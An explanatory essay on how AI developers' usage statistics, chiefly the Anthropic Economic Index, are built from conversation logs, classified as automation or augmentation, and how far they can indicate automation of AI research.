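# Usage Data from AI Developers as Evidence of Research Automation

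## What usage indices are and how a log becomes a statistic

A usage index is a statistic that an AI developer publishes repeatedly to summarise what people do with its models and how they do it. Developers compute it from telemetry, the records a product automatically collects about its own use, such as sessions, running time and tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). The main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic built the index to track the effect of AI on jobs, but the same figures are also relevant to AI R&D automation, the extent to which AI systems already do the work of developing AI. Developers' logs are one of the few places where early signs of this automation could appear.

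People reach the same model through different products, called surfaces. Claude.ai is a chat app. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that reads files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. Companies can also connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface for programs. If they buy that access from the developer rather than a cloud reseller, it is called "first-party API" access. Each surface leaves a different kind of record, and most published figures cover only some surfaces.

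Usage data are observational, meaning that they record what people chose to do rather than what they were assigned to do. A benchmark measures what a model can do on tasks its designers fixed in advance, whether or not anyone wants those tasks done. A survey collects people's own accounts of their behaviour. In a randomised trial, researchers give AI to some people or tasks at random and withhold it from others, which lets them measure what the AI changed. Logs don't depend on memory or candour as surveys do, and they can reveal uses that benchmark designers didn't think to test for. But they contain no comparison group, so a log of a thousand debugging sessions doesn't show how long the same bugs would have taken to fix without the model.

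### Who publishes the figures

Among AI developers, Anthropic has published the most about usage. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the software that turns Claude conversations into aggregate statistics. It also noted why such statistics were scarce: conversations are private, there are far too many to read, and usage data can reveal a company's customers to its competitors. The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), followed two months later. In September 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues) examined geography and business customers. Further reports followed in January, March and June 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

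Narrower studies appeared in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A day later, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analyses over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Both companies also report on their own staff. OpenAI does so in its research acceleration reports, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Outsiders can mostly use only what the companies choose to release, though Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data.

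### One session, step by step

The Economic Index has the best-documented pipeline, so this section follows one hypothetical session through it. An engineer is fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The training script crashes because the graphics processor runs out of memory. The engineer pastes the script and the error message into Claude.ai, and Claude suggests processing fewer examples at a time. The engineer runs the new version, gets a different error and pastes that in too. After six replies from Claude, the script runs.

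The session first has to be included in the sample. For the main analysis in the first Index paper, Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024, using only the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai. They left out business customers, including everyone on the API, so the session can't be in the sample if our engineer works through an employer's Enterprise account.

Tamkin and colleagues used two methods to draw random samples of conversations. The first samples Claude's replies at random and keeps the latest sampled reply from each conversation. A session with six replies is then roughly six times as likely to be included as a one-question chat. The transcript stops at the sampled reply, so it may end while the engineer's script is still crashing. The second method samples whole conversations with equal probability. Long sessions weigh more under the first method,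 which matters when studying long, delegated work. Programmers might also inflate their share by opening many short chats. Handa and colleagues checked this by counting accounts instead of conversations, and found that the distribution across broad occupational categories hardly changed.

The next step is Clio, the system that lets Anthropic study conversations without having staff read them. It first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. Others require a model to read the transcript, for example to summarize the user's overall request in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. For the engineer, the summary might be: "The user asked for help reducing memory use while fine-tuning a language model." This summary already leaves out the employer, the purpose of the model and the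 novelty of the research, even if the transcript included them.

Clio then groups similar summaries. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means treats each list as a point and places k centres among the points. It assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between summaries and their centres. The value of k can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact value secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster. To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then writes a title of at most about ten words. Claude then sorts the clusters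 into broader groups, and those groups into still broader ones.

How much this loses depends on the level at which you read the result. Tamkin and colleagues give a real example very close to the imaginary one, from a public collection of chats called WildChat. A user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. At the lowest level, Clio correctly placed the request under technical guidance on language model development. One level up, it fell under machine learning. At the top, it fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", together with a question about which things are epistemologically but not metaphysically real. So work on AI development is visible in the fine-grained clusters but can disappear from the headline categories.

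Privacy rules then remove some of the detail. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model deletes any remaining cluster descriptions that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw transcripts, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. They offer no mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to statistics, because such a guarantee is hard to give for free-text descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a test of Clio's privacy by outside researchers, examines whether private details can still leak.

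The Economic Index sets its threshold at 15 conversations from at least five accounts. A memory error is common enough to meet this threshold easily. A new training method used by only three people at one laboratory would not, however many conversations they had about it. The rule is sensible for protecting users, but it makes a small field harder to study from outside.

### Matching to occupations and labelling the interaction

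Clusters that emerge from the data are hard to connect with statistics on employment or wages, so the Index also sorts conversations into O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. In the first Index paper, Handa and colleagues started by having a small model answer yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes this a loose filter, and conversations unrelated to work still made up 23% of the data after filtering. Someone planning their own diet can count towards a dietitian's tasks, because the label describes the task and does not reliably identify who is asking.

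O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for the model to choose from in one step. Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 branches at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, the model picks the best match among the 12, then among the branches under it (about 40 on average), then among the tasks under that (again about 40). Allowing up to three tasks per conversation gave similar results, so the paper reports the simpler one-task version.

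The engineer's session could reasonably fall under either of two middle branches: programming and debugging of computer systems, which accounted for roughly 11% of conversations, or data science and machine learning, which accounted for about 2%. At the bottom level, it would probably fall under modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in November 2025, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations. That task covers both a crash in an online shop and a crash in the training of a language model, and a reader of the published table could not tell the two apart.

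The pipeline converts task counts into occupation counts by dividing each task's count equally among the occupations that list it. If 900 conversations match a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 300, regardless of the users' actual occupations.

A separate prompt instructs the model to classify how the user worked with Claude as one of five patterns, or as "None" if no pattern fits. Two of the patterns, "directive" and "feedback loop", count as automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input. The other three, "task iteration", "learning" and "validation", count as augmentation, in which the user and model work together. Our engineer mostly relayed error messages, a typical feedback loop, so the session counts as automation. If the engineer had rejected the first fix and steered Claude towards another, the same repair might have counted as task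 iteration, and so as augmentation.

In the final table, the session adds one conversation to the count for a task, a fraction of a conversation to each of several occupations, and one case to the count for automation. Dividing these counts by the total gives shares. Because the sample has a fixed size, the shares can show whether debugging makes up more or less of what people do with Claude than before, but not whether the total amount of debugging has doubled.

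### How well the labels agree with human judgment

Anthropic has published several checks on the pipeline, all by its own researchers. They vary a good deal in what they test.

| Step | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clio summaries (Tamkin and colleagues) | 200 conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate overall, 93% in the random half |
| Clio cluster membership (Tamkin and colleagues) | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | about 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |
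| Recovery of known topics (Tamkin and colleagues) | 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 topics | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| O*NET match (Handa and colleagues) | 150 conversations | 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% in the middle, 86% for single tasks |
| Interaction pattern (Handa and colleagues) | 150 conversations | 90.7% received the best label |

These are decent results for a system that costs little to run (Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations). But 150 is a small sample, and a result of 86% has a sampling error of five to six percentage points either way. The researchers used conversations from users who had submitted feedback, because privacy rules allowed them to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from the rest. For the O*NET match, the raters judged whether the model's choice was acceptable, which is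 an easier test to pass than having a person choose from the list without seeing the model's answer and then comparing the two.

The two-way split should be somewhat more than 90.7% accurate, because some labelling errors don't affect it. If the model mislabels a directive session as a feedback loop, that is an error in the table above, but the automation share stays the same because both patterns count as automation.

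Handa and colleagues compared two ways of computing the same statistic. In the usual one, the model matches individual conversations to O*NET. In the alternative, Clio first groups conversations into clusters and the model matches whole clusters. For broad occupational categories the two agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.95. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks, or 0.22 when comparing the rank order of tasks. The two samples covered different weeks and applied different filters, which may explain some of the disagreement. Handa and colleagues attribute it to near-duplicate O*NET tasks, because two reasonable classifiers will distribute the same conversations differently among them. Either way, one can put some weight on a statement like "computing work makes up over a third of use" and much less on a change in the share of a single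 task or of a category as fine-grained as AI development.

I would expect accuracy to be lower for long sessions, too.

Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio's summaries failed mainly by leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. They tested Clio on chats from 2024. A coding agent that works for hours on dozens of files produces a very different record, so the percentages in the table may not apply to it.

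### What changed in 2026

The original labels record the kind of task and the style of the exchange, but they don't distinguish a two-minute fix from a week of refactoring. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues) introduces five simple measures, called economic primitives, to fill this gap. Claude produces them by answering set questions about each transcript. They cover the complexity of the task, the skills of the human and the AI, the purpose (work, coursework or personal), the autonomy that the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeded.

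Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it involves little autonomy because Claude has almost nothing to decide. Complexity includes an estimate of how long a competent person would need to do the task without AI. This estimate averaged 3.1 hours across the Claude.ai sample, compared with about 15 minutes with Claude's help. The engineer's session would now have a time estimate, a "work" label, an autonomy score from 1 to 5 and a judgment of whether it succeeded.

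Those numbers are easy to overinterpret because Claude both estimates the hours and judges success from the transcript. On this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. Claude would presumably count the engineer's session as a success because the script ran. The log would not show whether the training run crashed again overnight or produced a useless model.

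The validation is also thinner than in the first paper. Appel and colleagues compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They revised or dropped the classifiers that did badly and describe the remaining nine as "directionally accurate", but don't give a rate of agreement. As outside evidence for the measures, they note that Claude's time estimates correlate with the time that software engineering tasks actually took. That correlation supports comparisons between groups of tasks, but it is weak support for multiplying 3.1 hours by the number of sessions to get hours saved.

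Two details in the January report affect comparisons between figures. The API sample consists of single pairs of prompt and response, because nothing in the data links one request to the next. If the engineer had worked through the API, the six replies would have been six unconnected records. The classifier had also changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues say that such switches tend to have modest effects, but when a trend is also modest, the switch could account for a fair part of it.

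Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a seven-day window, and a single week can be unrepresentative. For its March report, for example, Anthropic (2026) sampled 5 to 12 February, which coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic instead sampled a share of conversations every day over a period that included mid-April and May. Usage varied considerably by day. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. With a continuous series, an analyst can at least see whether a jump in usage lasts.

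The same report introduced a classifier for outputs, which it calls artifacts. The classifier sorts the main output of each conversation into one of more than 30 categories, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. It found an output in 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The engineer's output would be a script. This measure is closer to what people get from a session, but it doesn't distinguish a script that someone runs every day from one that someone deletes.

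Anthropic also used the outputs to compare surfaces. Among conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Human involvement in the same kind of product can therefore vary greatly by surface, and a statistic that pools surfaces will change when people switch between them.

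### From the log to faster research

If a usage index shows a rising share of automated coding sessions, many readers will want to infer research acceleration, a rise in the pace of AI research progress as distinct from a rise in activity. That inference depends on five premises and fails if any one of them is false.

1. The label is right. The session that the model marks as automated software work really is that, and the error rate hasn't shifted since the previous report. This is the premise that the published human checks address, for chats and for broad categories more convincingly than for agents and single tasks.

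2. The label captures delegation. The engineer's session counted as automation, yet the engineer chose the goal, ran every version and decided when to stop. In the other direction, a user may take a one-shot answer and rework it heavily outside the chat window, where no log records it.

3. The sample covers research work. The people whose sessions would matter most are those at leading AI companies, and they may work under business accounts, on internal tools or with another developer's models. A sample of consumer chats could miss nearly all of them.

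4. Delegated work adds useful output. The engineer got a working script, but might have fixed the bug alone in ten minutes, or might never have bothered with the experiment if help had not been so cheap. The log contains neither of those alternatives.

5. The additional output speeds up progress. More scripts and more experiments help only as far as they relieve whatever is holding the research back. Liao and colleagues make the point about science in general: productivity gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If the engineer's laboratory is short of computing power, or of good ideas about what to train, a script that works by lunchtime may simply wait in the queue.

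## Automation and augmentation

Whether a label captures delegation depends on what "automation" means. Usage indices took the word from economics, where it concerns the demand for human labour, but apply it to something else. Anthropic's index uses it to describe how one user behaved in one session.

Economists often model a job as a bundle of tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, that either people or machines can do. Handa and colleagues trace this approach to the economist David Autor and his co-authors. A technology substitutes for labour when it takes over a task that people used to do, so that the same output needs fewer hours of human work. It complements labour when it makes people's remaining work more valuable, which can increase demand for their labour. One technology can do both. If a model writes all of a laboratory's test code, the engineers who used to write tests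 have less to do, but the researchers who decide what to test may become more valuable because each idea takes less work to try.

Usage logs alone can't show which effect is larger. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a calculation that converts Claude's estimates of time saved into growth in US labour productivity over the next decade. The same usage data give different results depending on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily workers can shift from one of their tasks to another. At an elasticity of 1, the implied gain is 1.8 percentage points a year. At 0.5, the tasks depend on one another, so the ones that AI speeds up least hold back the rest, and the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. At 1.5, workers can concentrate on the tasks where AI helps most, and the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Anthropic also cites an argument by the economists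 Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating part of a job can raise a worker's income, because the tasks AI can't do become more valuable, at least until AI does the whole job.

Technology could both replace and complement labour in many tasks, so a scheme with only two categories will often force a choice between them. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. For each task that technology could feasibly take on, the model classified the technology as substituting for workers, augmenting them, or doing both with neither clearly predominating. Roughly 45% to 55% of these tasks fell into the "both" category. These figures reflect a model's judgment of what is feasible rather than a count of what employers have done, and they cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

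### The five session patterns

Anthropic's labels avoid this difficulty by describing only the exchange between user and model. In the examples below, a hypothetical researcher is training a language model.

| Pattern | Counts as | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | automation | hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | "Turn this training log into a spreadsheet." |
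| Feedback loop | automation | hands over a task and reports back as needed | pastes in each new error message until the script runs |
| Task iteration | augmentation | refines the work together with Claude | "Better, but drop the third baseline and use a log scale," and so on for several rounds |
| Learning | augmentation | asks for information or an explanation | "Why does the loss jump when I raise the learning rate?" |
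| Validation | augmentation | asks for comments on their own work | "Does my evaluation script leak any test data?" |

The line between feedback loops and task iteration is the hardest to draw. *AI's impact on software development* (Anthropic, 2025) defined a feedback loop as task completion guided by "environmental feedback", which fits an error message well. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual. The feedback there is the user's own taste, so one could reasonably call the exchange task iteration. Nothing suggests that Anthropic moved the boundary deliberately, but any drift in how the classifier applies it changes the headline figure, because feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation.

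Both automation and augmentation sessions can either replace human labour or complement it. Suppose a startup founder spends an afternoon refining a website with Claude. The index counts this as augmentation, but a freelance designer may have lost a job, and the log would not show it. This kind of substitution does seem to happen. In the survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, 27% of respondents reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

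Automation can also create work. A researcher who hands over all data cleaning may run twice as many experiments and then need an assistant to keep up with the results. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. Users with more automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and four other aspects of their work over the coming year. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. This is weak evidence about wages, since it consists of forecasts by people who chose to answer, and enthusiasts may delegate more, although the pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. Still, one would expect these users to be less optimistic if an automated session usually meant that the user was on the way to losing work.

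### The series since 2025

| Data from | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 56% augmentation, 41% automation (27% directive) | not covered |
| August 2025 | 47% augmentation, 49% automation (39% directive) | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% augmentation, 45% automation (32% directive) | about 75% automation (64% directive) |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | automation sharply lower |

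Handa and colleagues originally reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation for the first row. The later figures are slightly lower, apparently because Anthropic's total now includes conversations that fit none of the five patterns.

The rise in directive use to 39% attracted the most attention because it put automation ahead of augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations in the September 2025 report. Models may have become good enough to get things right on the first attempt, or users may have learned to trust them with whole tasks. Changes in coding fit the first explanation fairly well. Writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The researchers also checked whether the mix of tasks had changed, and found that directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories. They couldn't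 rule out a change in who was using Claude.

Three months later, much of the rise had gone. Anthropic suggested that new features, including file creation and a memory that persists between chats, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It thought the long-run trend still pointed towards automation but that the August data had overstated its speed. Subtracting directive use from total automation shows that feedback loops went from about 14% of conversations to 10% and then back up to 13%. Some of the lost directive use therefore seems to have shifted to feedback loops, which also count as automation, so total automation moved less than directive use did.

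The March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) analysed a week of February data and found small increases in learning and validation. The trade news site PPC Land gives the resulting augmentation share as 53%, one point above November's. By then the series had risen, fallen and roughly levelled off within a range of eight points.

Is eight points a lot? With a million conversations, random sampling error is only about a tenth of a point, so most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Imagine a classifier with 85% sensitivity, meaning that it recognises 85% of the sessions that really are automated, and 85% specificity, meaning that it correctly rejects 85% of those that aren't. If the true share of automated sessions is p, then

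published share = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70p.

A true share of 40% is measured as 43%, and a true share of 60% is measured as 57%, so a rise of 20 points looks like a rise of 14. The errors pull every figure towards 50%. A classifier with constant error rates therefore understates a real change in the share, but it can't produce a change when there was none.

A new classifier can change the measured share of automation even when usage stays the same. Suppose the true share is 45% and Anthropic's old model gives 46.5%. If Anthropic replaces that model with one that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the measured share rises to 51.5%, and automation appears to have overtaken augmentation.

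The measured share of automation depends partly on which model classifies the conversations. The August 2025 figure of 49% came from Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues reran the same data with the previous classifier, Sonnet 3.7, they got 45%. Directive use still rose significantly, but automation probably would not have overtaken augmentation, because augmentation would have been at 51% if about 4% of conversations still fit no pattern. Anthropic switched classifiers again for November, and automation fell by four points. The fall may be real, but the earlier switch alone had made a difference of the same size.

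The March report also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less directive than newer users, by 8.7 percentage points according to PPC Land. They iterated more, and their conversations succeeded more often. Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that experienced, sophisticated users might automate more. The comparison is weakened by the absence of people who tried Claude and gave up from the long-standing group. It is still relevant to research because Anthropic lists AI research among the kinds of request whose users had been on the platform longest. If the people doing this work tend to challenge and revise the model's output, a low automation share in chat could accompany very heavy use of AI in research.

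### Chats and coding agents

The April 2025 software study provides the cleanest comparison between Claude Code and Claude.ai. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interactions from 6 to 13 April, split between the two products. It kept only the chats about coding and gave the two products equal weight.

| Pattern | Claude Code | Coding chats on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
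| All automation, as published | 79% | 49% |

The study's figures are mostly consistent. The two patterns on Claude Code add up to 79.6%, which is a trivial mismatch. There is a larger discrepancy in the share of Claude Code conversations that involve enterprise work, which is 13% in the summary but 23.8% in the body. The 13% appears to be the share of startup work on Claude.ai, copied into the wrong place. Anthropic treats the breakdown by customer as preliminary because its classifier could only infer the customer from context.

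The 30-point gap in automation is large enough to survive a good deal of label error, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't assign people to surfaces at random. A programmer who wants to hand over a job will open the agent, while one who wants to understand a bug may prefer the chat. People also stayed involved in much of the work classed as automated. Of the 79% of Claude Code sessions in that category, about 45% were feedback loops, in which someone kept coming back with results. Anthropic noted that agents blur the boundary between its two categories and that the scheme would probably need extending.

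When people move between a chat app and a coding agent, they change the automation share of both. In an invented sample of 200 chats, 90 are automated, or 45%. Fifty of the chats are about coding, and 40 of those are automated. If the users behind the coding chats switch to a coding agent and work exactly as before, the chat app keeps 150 chats, of which 50 are automated, so its automation share falls to 33%. The agent's share is 80%. A reader who sees only the chat data would conclude that people had become more reluctant to delegate, although nobody delegates less. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who or what it covers.

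Pooling the surfaces doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the agent's log counts one record per session, the combined share is still 45%. If it instead splits each session into ten records, each carrying the session's label, there are 150 chat records and 500 agent records. Of these 650 records, 450 are automated, so the pooled share is 69%. The same work can thus produce an automated share of 33%, 45% or 69%, depending on what the analyst counts.

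The migration of programmers away from chat probably has little effect on the actual chat figures. In the April 2025 study, coding chats had about 18 percentage points more feedback loops than other chats and 11 points less directive use, so they were only about 7 points more automated. Between August and November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks fell from 36% to 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Losing two points of a category that is 7 points more automated would lower the automated share by roughly 0.1 points, but the share actually fell by four. The effect would be larger if the coding chats that left were the most heavily delegated ones, which is plausible. But Anthropic found the shift towards augmentation across many kinds of work, so migration by programmers can't be the main cause.

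The mix of traffic may explain much more in the API data. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and Anthropic explains that the agent splits coding work into small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. Anthropic reports that API automation "decreased sharply", although one would expect an influx of highly automated coding sessions to raise it.

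The most likely explanation for the fall in API automation is that a single request from an agent session doesn't look like the whole session. A request in the middle of a long job might contain a file to inspect or a half-finished plan to check. Read alone, it could look like a person asking for feedback, or fit none of the five patterns. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's own account of the API. Anthropic reports that augmentation rose only slightly while automation fell sharply, which is possible only if more records ended up outside the five patterns. On this reading, the measured share of automation fell because agents were doing more of the work, which most people would call an increase in automation.

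### How much the model decides

Calculations, translations and answers to simple questions score lowest on Anthropic's autonomy scale, which runs from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Apps, games and presentations score highest because they require many choices that the user hasn't specified.

One surface can have a larger share of automated use than another but a lower average autonomy score. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API records counted as automated, compared with 45% of chats, yet Anthropic found that chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. A company that sends invoices through the API for sorting leaves Claude very little to decide, while a user who asks for help designing a game may spend an hour in discussion and still leave most of the design to Claude.

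In the June 2026 report, Anthropic used the scale to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork, and Claude Code scored higher on 26 of 31 kinds of output. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets and averaged 0.37 across all conversations. About a third of the average gap came from differences in what people made with each product, and the other two-thirds came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Better models account for some of the difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable model class, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

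The difference of a third of a point can't be called small by comparison with the gap for blog posts, 13 rounds of chat against one prompt in Claude Code, because the two figures measure different things. A writer who sends 13 corrections may still leave most of the wording to Claude. The scale is also crude, and there is no reason to think the step from 1 to 2 adds as much freedom as the step from 4 to 5. The average can therefore stay flat despite an important change at the top of the scale. On Claude.ai, it went from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February, according to PPC Land.

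### Sessions that don't fit the labels

Many AI research sessions are hard to classify as automation or augmentation because the log doesn't record edits made outside the chat. For example, a researcher might ask for the methods section of a paper, get a draft in one reply, and rewrite two-thirds of it in a text editor. That session is classified as directive, which counts as automation. If the researcher had typed the same corrections into the chat, it would have been classified as task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The missing edits can also distort trends. When Claude.ai gained the ability to create files, some users may have started revising documents there that they used to revise elsewhere. Measured augmentation would then rise because the log had started to include revisions that users were already making. This could be part of the shift that Anthropic saw in November 2025.

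The engineer with the memory error mostly relayed error messages. Anthropic points out that a human is still involved in such a feedback loop, if only to carry messages. If the engineer had a coding agent that ran the script and read the errors itself, one instruction would replace six rounds of copying and pasting, and the session would change from a feedback loop to directive use. Both patterns count as automation, so the headline share would stay the same, even though the engineer would no longer do any work between the first request and the working script. This is one of the changes that matter most to anyone looking for the automation of AI research, and only the split between the two patterns would show it.

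Usage data can count the same work in different ways. Suppose an agent watches a training run overnight, checking it every five minutes for eight hours. If the researcher started the agent from an ordinary Claude Code window, the night counts as one session with one human prompt. If the agent runs through the API, the same night can leave 96 or more separate records. If a script launched the agent with no person present, the session falls outside Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. In that study, deploying, running and monitoring software made up 14% of sessions in October 2025 and 21% in April 2026. Anthropic says the excluded runs are a substantial share of activity, and they may well contain more work of this type.

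The label "directive" also doesn't distinguish an agent that restarts a crashed run exactly as instructed from one that diagnoses the crash and changes the learning rate. How often a person has to step in, which OpenAI looks at for its own agents, would be more informative here. It also isn't obvious that the agent has replaced any labour. An engineer may have previously got up at night to check the run, or the run may have sat idle until morning, in which case the agent saves computing time but doesn't save anyone work.

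Perhaps the most common case is a single delegated step in a project that a person leads. For example, a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs twelve training runs, and asks Claude Code to plot the results. The plotting session is fully automated, though it may be a small part of the project. To determine who was in charge, Anthropic built a classifier that lists the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

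Claude also did more work between prompts when it made more of the decisions. Where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, each prompt led to about eight actions by Claude. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16. The number of actions also rose with expertise, from about five per prompt for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task to about 12 for those it rated as experts. A long stretch of independent work can therefore mean that the user gave up control or that the user knew precisely what to ask for.

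This measure comes closer to what one wants to know about research than the automation share does, but it has limits. A model makes every attribution, and Anthropic concedes that some sessions are too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable check. As Anthropic describes it, the calculation also gives a decision about a file name the same weight as a decision about the experiment. Finally, the classifier is applied only to the session itself. If the researcher had worked out the hypothesis the day before, in an hour of questions and answers with Claude, that conversation would probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation, even if Claude proposed the hypothesis.

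## Whose work the data covers

A correctly labelled session still describes only the person who ran it, and some kinds of people run far more of the published sessions than others. How much this matters depends on which population and statistic the reader is interested in. A sample is representative of a population for a given statistic if the statistic is the same in both, apart from random error. Readers of usage data usually want to learn about all workers, all software developers, or researchers at frontier AI companies (the few firms that train the most capable models).

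One dataset can serve one of these targets well and another badly. Divide people into groups. Let s be a group's share of the sample, t its share of the target population, and x the fraction of its sessions that count as automation. If x is the same in the sample and the target, and everyone runs the same number of sessions, then

sample average − target average = the sum over all groups of (s − t) × x.

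Suppose people in computing jobs automate 60% of their sessions and everyone else automates 40%. If 30% of the people in a sample have computing jobs, the sample average is 46%. In the US workforce, where such jobs make up about 4% of employment, the average would be about 41%. For software developers alone it would be 60%. An analyst who knows each person's occupation can get all three numbers from the same sample by changing the weights.

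Reweighting can't help when a group is missing. With no frontier researchers in the sample, s is zero and x is unknown. They could automate 30% of their sessions or 95%, and the published average would still be 46%. The formula also works only if developers who use Claude behave like developers who use something else. People who use no AI have no sessions, so they don't appear in any log.

### What gets into each dataset

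The Economic Index covers only Anthropic's customers. Its June 2026 report draws on chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the first-party API. It omits requests that reach Claude through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Google. Large companies often prefer to buy through a cloud provider they already use, so the missing requests are probably not a random sample. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts, so those prompts can't be classified. Organisations with valuable secrets, such as a laboratory working on its next model, have the most reason to want such terms.

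OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a recurring set of statistics on business customers, covers companies' use of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, but no individual subscribers. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) covers the conversations on advanced science and mathematics within a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2025.

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out, besides other vendors |
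|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, January 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude.ai and first-party API transcripts from November 2025 | cloud resellers |
| Economic Index, June 2026 (Anthropic) | chat, Cowork, Claude Code, first-party API | cloud resellers |
| Study of expertise in Claude Code (Anthropic) | about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people | runs with no person present |
| Study of scientific research (Anthropic) | research sessions on personal plans, August and September 2026 | business accounts, programmatic use |
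| *Enterprise signals* (OpenAI) | business customers | individual subscribers |
| *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (OpenAI) | ChatGPT messages on advanced topics | coding agents, the API |
| *Science at the Frontier* (Liao and colleagues) | 1,819 academics on one ChatGPT plan | scientists in industry |

Some of these rows may well include researchers at frontier AI companies, but none of the sources reports them separately, and several exclude the accounts these researchers would most likely use at work.

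Even a large sample can cover little of each person's work. The Claude Code study has an average of 1.7 sessions per person over about seven months. Anthropic also puts average use at 20 hours a week in that study, so the sample includes only a tiny part of what a typical user did. This is enough to compare novices with experts across many thousands of people, but it is of little use for following one research project from idea to result, which is closer to what one would need to see whether the research got faster.

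### Shares without volumes

Most published figures are shares, and a share can fall while the amount of work it represents grows. Computer and mathematical tasks went from 36% to 34% of Claude.ai conversations between August and November 2025. If the total number of conversations doubled over that period, the number in this category rose by almost 90%; if the total stayed flat, the number fell by about 6%. Anthropic doesn't publish the total alongside the share, so readers can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

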